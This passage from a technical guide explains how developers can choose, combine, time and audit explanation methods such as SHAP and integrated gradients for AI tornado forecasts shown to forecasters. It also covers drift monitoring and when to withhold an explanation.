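There is less evidence for showing explanations only after a surprise, but it is more specific. Flora and colleagues cite a 2021 review of a US research programme on explainable AI, which found that explanations could make users perform worse by giving them more to think about. Explanations helped mainly when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. Similarly, the second algorithm in the TORP experiment added little confidence for isolated supercells, which forecasters could recognise on radar, and more for marginal storms and rotation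 within lines of storms.

Recommending that explanations appear only when a forecaster is surprised is easier than defining surprise. The 2022 graphic stayed hidden until someone clicked on a storm, and some participants still felt overloaded, so leaving the choice to the forecaster may not be enough. A forecaster can also need an explanation without being surprised. The 17% tornado probability for the Nevada supercell might have seemed about right, and a rule based on surprise would then have hidden the explanation when the forecasters risked counting the high cloud base twice.

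The two remedies probably work best together. Forecasters who see explanations only in unusual cases will get little practice at reading them, and those cases are often the most urgent. Replayed storms could provide the practice, as long as they include some that the model got wrong.

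## Choosing, combining and checking methods within a time budget

Developers can choose a method in five steps. They state the decision the explanation should support, divide up the available time, list what they can do with the forecast model, pick the method that loses the least fidelity within those limits, and test it before forecasters rely on it.

### Start with the decision

A forecaster checking whether the model has already accounted for a high cloud base needs the sign and rough size of one attribution. A forecaster deciding which storm to examine first mostly needs the probabilities. Someone investigating a missed tornado the next day may want attributions for every input and can wait hours for them.

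Developers should write down the decision together with the errors that could change it. For the cloud-base question, getting the sign wrong would be serious, but showing −7 percentage points instead of −8 would hardly matter. A method that can't show negative contributions is therefore unsuitable here, however fast it is.

*Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) matches methods to uses in this way for a fraud-detection system with a limit of 200 milliseconds. Extracting general rules from the model scored highest for usefulness but was too slow for live decisions, so the paper assigns it to periodic audits. SHAP was fast enough for live decisions. The paper assigns counterfactuals, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision, to disputed transactions. Its latency assessments are based on typical running times, so a developer would still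 have to measure the actual times.

### Divide the time

The time budget has to cover gathering data, making the forecast, computing the explanation and reading it. The refresh interval usually sets the outer limit. *ShaTS* (2025), which explains alarms from industrial sensors that report every second, treats any method that takes longer than that as unsuitable for live use. In its tests, larger SHAP configurations often needed more than the graphics processor's 16 gigabytes of memory, so developers should plan for memory too.

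Suppose a neural network forecasts 40 storms every 120 seconds. Gathering data and making the forecasts takes the first 60 seconds of each cycle, which leaves 60 for explanation. Explaining the forecasts by sampling, at 6.2 seconds per storm, would take 248 seconds on one processor. Eight processors, each handling five storms, would finish in 31 seconds.

A forecaster who spent 10 seconds reading each explanation would need 400 seconds to read all 40. Even if computing were instant, the forecaster could read only six in the time available, so reading time is the tighter limit. Switching to a boosted-tree model that TreeSHAP could explain in 0.3 milliseconds per storm would cut the computing to 12 milliseconds but wouldn't shorten the reading.

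The order in which the program computes explanations matters more than its total speed. If it waits until all 40 are ready, the forecaster has 29 seconds left and can read two. If it starts with the eight highest-priority storms, one on each processor, those explanations are ready after 6.2 seconds and the forecaster can read five. Checking radar and preparing warnings also take time, so reading three per cycle is probably more realistic.

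### Pick the least lossy method that fits

Developers' access to the model limits which explanation methods they can use. Tree methods need the trees, gradient methods need a differentiable network, and sampling methods need only the ability to run the model on chosen inputs. If the office receives only finished probabilities, it can display the storm's measurements beside them, but it shouldn't present those measurements as the model's reasons.

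| Method | Preparation | Latency | Main loss | Visible sign of failure | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | Little or none | Usually well under a second | Little, though one version can credit an input the model doesn't need | Attributions don't add up to the forecast | First choice for most tree models |
| Tree interpreter | None | About as long as the forecast | Substituted target | None in a single explanation | Forests with thousands of inputs, if TreeSHAP is too slow |
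| Sampling | Choosing past storms | Often seconds | Estimation error | Signs or rankings change with the random seed | Models that developers can run but not inspect |
| Plain gradient | None | A small multiple of the forecast time | Substituted target | Values near zero despite a confident forecast | Finding where a small change in the weather would matter |
| Integrated gradients | Choosing a baseline | Often 20 or more gradient calculations | Substituted target if the aim is Shapley values, plus some estimation error | Attributions don't add up to the change from the baseline | Contributions in neural networks |
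| Trained explainer | Often hours, repeated for each model version | Usually milliseconds | Estimation error that waiting can't reduce, and mismatch after an update | Often none on screen, though separately trained explainers may disagree | Slow models with many requests |
| Borrowed explanations and effect curves | Computing them for past storms | Almost none for a simple lookup | Mismatch | Contributions don't add up to the current forecast | Training, or a clearly labelled stopgap |
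| Template of input values | Choosing the slots and labels | Almost none | Omission | The probability jumps while the displayed values barely change | A quick view of every storm |

In the 40-storm case, sampling fits within the time limit on eight processors, so the office doesn't need to train an explainer. If each model run took 10 milliseconds instead of one, sampling would take 62 seconds for a single storm and miss the limit. The office could then use integrated gradients if it had access to the network's gradients, or a trained explainer if it didn't.

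Developers should try to speed up their current method without losing fidelity before they accept a less faithful one. Rajkumar and colleagues cut the time for one explanation in their data-centre system from 2.6 seconds to 0.06 without changing the gradient calculations, by having the graphics processor do many of them at once.

A slower method isn't necessarily more faithful. In one study, the main method, which explains why an alarm score has changed, took 59 milliseconds, compared with 13 for a simple form of integrated gradients. On average, masking the readings that each method ranked highest slightly reduced the score change for integrated gradients and slightly increased it for the slower method. The test covered only 50 cases from one trained model, so it doesn't settle which method is better in general.

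Developers who are still building the forecast model can also train it to output attributions with its predictions. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes one such model, ShapPFN. It took an average of 0.06 seconds to produce an explanation, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.95 with KernelSHAP's. The comparison covered only data sets with few inputs. ShapPFN's attributions explained 96% of the variation in KernelSHAP's values, but only 18% when the same design was trained without a term that rewarded accurate attributions. An office that adopted this approach would be replacing its forecast model, so it would also have to retest the forecasts.

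### Combine methods in layers

The forecaster can read only a few explanations per cycle, so most storms should get something shorter. In the 40-storm case, every storm could have a template showing its probability, the change since the last refresh, a few important measurements and any warning about bad data. Even at one second each, reading 40 templates would take most of the minute, so the program should sort the storms by priority and hide the details until the forecaster points to a storm.

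The next layer is a local explanation for each storm whose probability is near the level at which the office would consider a warning. If that level is 30% and eight storms have probabilities between 20% and 40%, the program would explain those eight first and open the explanations for the three with the highest priority.

A rule based only on that range would have missed the Nevada supercell, whose probability was 17%. The program should therefore include any storm that the forecaster has marked as a concern or whose probability has jumped, and explain any other storm on request. Abolfadl's payment system explains only payments that trigger an alert (98 of 2,000 in one timing test). This saves computing, but a similar rule for storms would leave out any that the model wrongly rated as harmless.

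In the last layer, the program computes a slow reference explanation after the event. Using 10,000 random orders instead of 200 in the sampling example reduces the standard error from 0.7 percentage points to 0.1, but takes 310 seconds per storm. Developers can use the reference to audit the fast explanation, and forecasters can use it to review a poor forecast, which is one of the uses Mahendran and colleagues suggest for explanations of weather models.

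If the office uses a trained explainer for the middle layer, it can send doubtful cases to sampling, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose. The benefit depends on how well the program recognises doubtful cases. On census data, the half of cases that their check rated most reliable had a mean squared error below 0.003, compared with 0.014 for all cases. On data about news articles, the reduction was smaller, from 0.032 to 0.025. An office would need to test the check on its own storms before deciding how many explanations to leave unchecked.

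### Test the whole display before use

When developers replay a recorded outbreak, they should time single requests as well as large batches, as Tolay did for TreeSHAP with 1 to 5,000 cases. Tolay also warns against reporting only the ratio of explanation time to prediction time. A 20-millisecond explanation of a 20-microsecond prediction has a ratio of 1,000, but the forecaster would barely notice the wait.

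Methods that use the same number of model runs can also take very different amounts of time. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) gave several methods 50 runs each of a time-series forecasting model. KernelSHAP took 0.03 seconds per case, while TimeSHAP, a method designed for time series, took 2.0 seconds.

Summary timing figures can also mislead. In Abolfadl's timing test, the median explanation time was zero milliseconds because most payments weren't explained, so developers should report times only for the cases they explained. The 99th-percentile times for the separate stages added up to 12.4 milliseconds, but 99% of complete requests finished within 8.0 milliseconds because the stages were rarely all slow on the same request. Developers therefore need to time the whole request to know how long the forecaster waits.

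Developers have to set their own pass mark for fidelity, since Mahendran and colleagues found no widely accepted measures. For the cloud-base question, they might require that contributions of at least two percentage points have the wrong sign in no more than 2% of storms. They should choose the limit before seeing the results and apply it separately to tornadic storms.

The test has to use the exact software that will run during a shift. When Abolfadl exported a tree model to another file format, its scores changed by less than a ten-millionth on average. But the alert threshold was very low, so these changes reversed 774 of 303,129 decisions and raised the number of alerts by 12%. If a storm display took its forecast from one copy of a model and its explanation from another, the forecast and explanation could similarly disagree near a warning threshold.

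Tests of a template should include cases where a slot has nothing to report. Abolfadl's report generator once stated that an alert rested on "0 related payment(s)", which implied evidence from other payments when there was none.

### Keep checking during live use

Cloud providers offer tools that monitor attributions in live systems. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* describes a service that compares each input's attributions with those in the training data or in earlier live data. The service runs once a day by default and at most once an hour, so it can track changes over a season but can't check a two-minute forecast before someone uses it.

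AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* describes a similar service, which AWS closed to new customers on 30 July 2026. It gives the live ranking of inputs a score:

$$\text{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of inputs, $f_i$ is the input ranked $i$th in the training data, $f'_i$ is the input ranked $i$th in live use, and $a$ is an input's attribution in the training data. A score of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and the service raises an alert when the score falls below 0.90. In AWS's example, completely reversing the ranking of three inputs gives a score of 0.69.

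The check can miss smaller changes. Suppose rotation, shear and cloud base have average attributions of 12, 10 and 5 percentage points in training. If rotation and shear swap places in live use, the score is 0.96 and the check raises no alert. According to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, the check also uses only global attributions, so it can't catch a bad explanation of a single storm.

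These services are useful partly because the true outcome often arrives late. Google Cloud says its engineers monitor attributions when they can't yet compare predictions with what happened, and reports of storm damage can also be slow. *FMMO* (2026) combines this kind of monitoring with an estimate of the model's current accuracy. Attributions can also change without a fault in the model. Google Cloud lists seasonal changes among the common causes, so an office should compare June with earlier Junes before suspecting the model.

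Stable attributions don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, followed a fraud detector through four periods. The rankings of its inputs stayed similar, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between neighbouring periods. But replacing the five top-ranked inputs with typical values moved the model's score 9% less in the last period than in the first. The test had no reference explanation, so some of that fall may reflect changes in the transactions rather than lower fidelity.

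Developers need an audit to measure fidelity directly. Each month, they could compare a random sample of 200 displayed explanations with slow references. At 310 seconds each, the references would take about 17 hours on one processor or two hours on eight processors. If 10 of the 200 explanations had a wrong sign, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 9%.

If one storm in 100 is tornadic, a random sample of 200 will contain only about two. The audit should add every tornadic storm and every missed event, and report them separately so that they don't distort the overall rate. Even if it found no sign errors in 30 tornadic storms, the true error rate for such storms could be as high as 10% because the sample is small.

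The audit also needs a record of what forecasters saw. Abolfadl's system logs the displayed explanation, the model version and the timings when it makes each decision. A storm program that uses sampling would need such a log, because a rerun could give different numbers.

The comparison needs to be repeated after each model update. Ozechi tested the original model's explanations on updated models. The inputs those explanations ranked highest changed the updated models' scores only 72–77% as much as the top inputs from the updated models' own explanations. They still changed the scores about 14 to 16 times as much as randomly chosen inputs, so an outdated explanation may look reasonable. The study covered one data set and one type of model, and storm models could behave differently.

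Developers can run the old and new forecast models on the same saved storms and compute a reference explanation for each. The difference between the two references shows how much the model has changed. The difference between the new model's fast explanation and its reference shows how much fidelity the fast method loses. If the second difference has grown, the office should withhold the fast explanation until the developers have fixed it.

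### When an explanation is approximate, old or unavailable

The program should have a rule for each problem it can detect:

| Problem | What the program does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Time ran out before sampling settled a sign | Shows the other contributions | "Approximate: effect of cloud base unclear" |
| A new forecast has replaced the one explained | Keeps the old explanation for one refresh at most | "Explains the 18:18 forecast, not the 18:20 one" |
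| The explainer and forecast model have different versions | Withholds the explanation | "Unavailable: forecast model updated" |
| The attributions don't add up to the required total | Withholds the explanation and records the error | "Unavailable: calculation failed" |

The time on an explanation's label should be the time of the weather data. In 2012 the US National Transportation Safety Board warned pilots that cockpit radar displays gave the age of the combined image, not of the radar data in it, as AIN's *NTSB Issues Safety Alert for Nexrad Users* (2012) reported. The data could be up to 20 minutes older than the display indicated, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Alerts Pilots on Weather Radar Display Problem* (2012). Similarly, if a program finishes an explanation at 18:21 for a forecast that used 18:18 data, the label should read "18:18", not "18:21".

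Showing "unavailable" is safer than leaving the panel empty, because a forecaster could take an empty panel to mean that no input had much influence. The probability and the template should stay on screen, since neither depends on the explanation.

### When to show no explanation

The program should hold back an explanation if the storm calls for an immediate warning, if the explanation has failed its checks, or if the method did badly on that type of storm in the audit.

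It is harder to decide whether to show a sound explanation to a hurried forecaster. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), 28 people assessed pathology images with advice from an AI. Time pressure raised their average reliance on the advice from 0.49 to 0.55, while their confidence hardly changed. A hurried forecaster may likewise rely more on the model's probability, which makes it more important that an explanation helps them notice when the model is wrong.

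*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, largely when the predictions were wrong, but didn't make their decisions more accurate overall. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025), which proposes a model that explains its own predictions, warns that fast and accessible explanations could lead to superficial trust.

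*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) tested explanations under pressure by having people spot deceptive hotel reviews. With LIME explanations, time pressure made people worse at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Without explanations, it mainly affected their ability to reject wrong advice. The harm isn't inevitable, because when the pressure came from payment instead of time, people with LIME got better at accepting correct advice and no worse at rejecting wrong advice.

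These experiments support keeping explanations closed by default when a forecaster has only seconds to decide, with the option to open one for a specific question. None of them involved forecasters, though, and they don't justify removing explanations from warning desks altogether. If forecasters working through replayed storms accept more wrong probabilities with the explanation than without it, the office should stop showing it during warnings and keep it for training and reviews.
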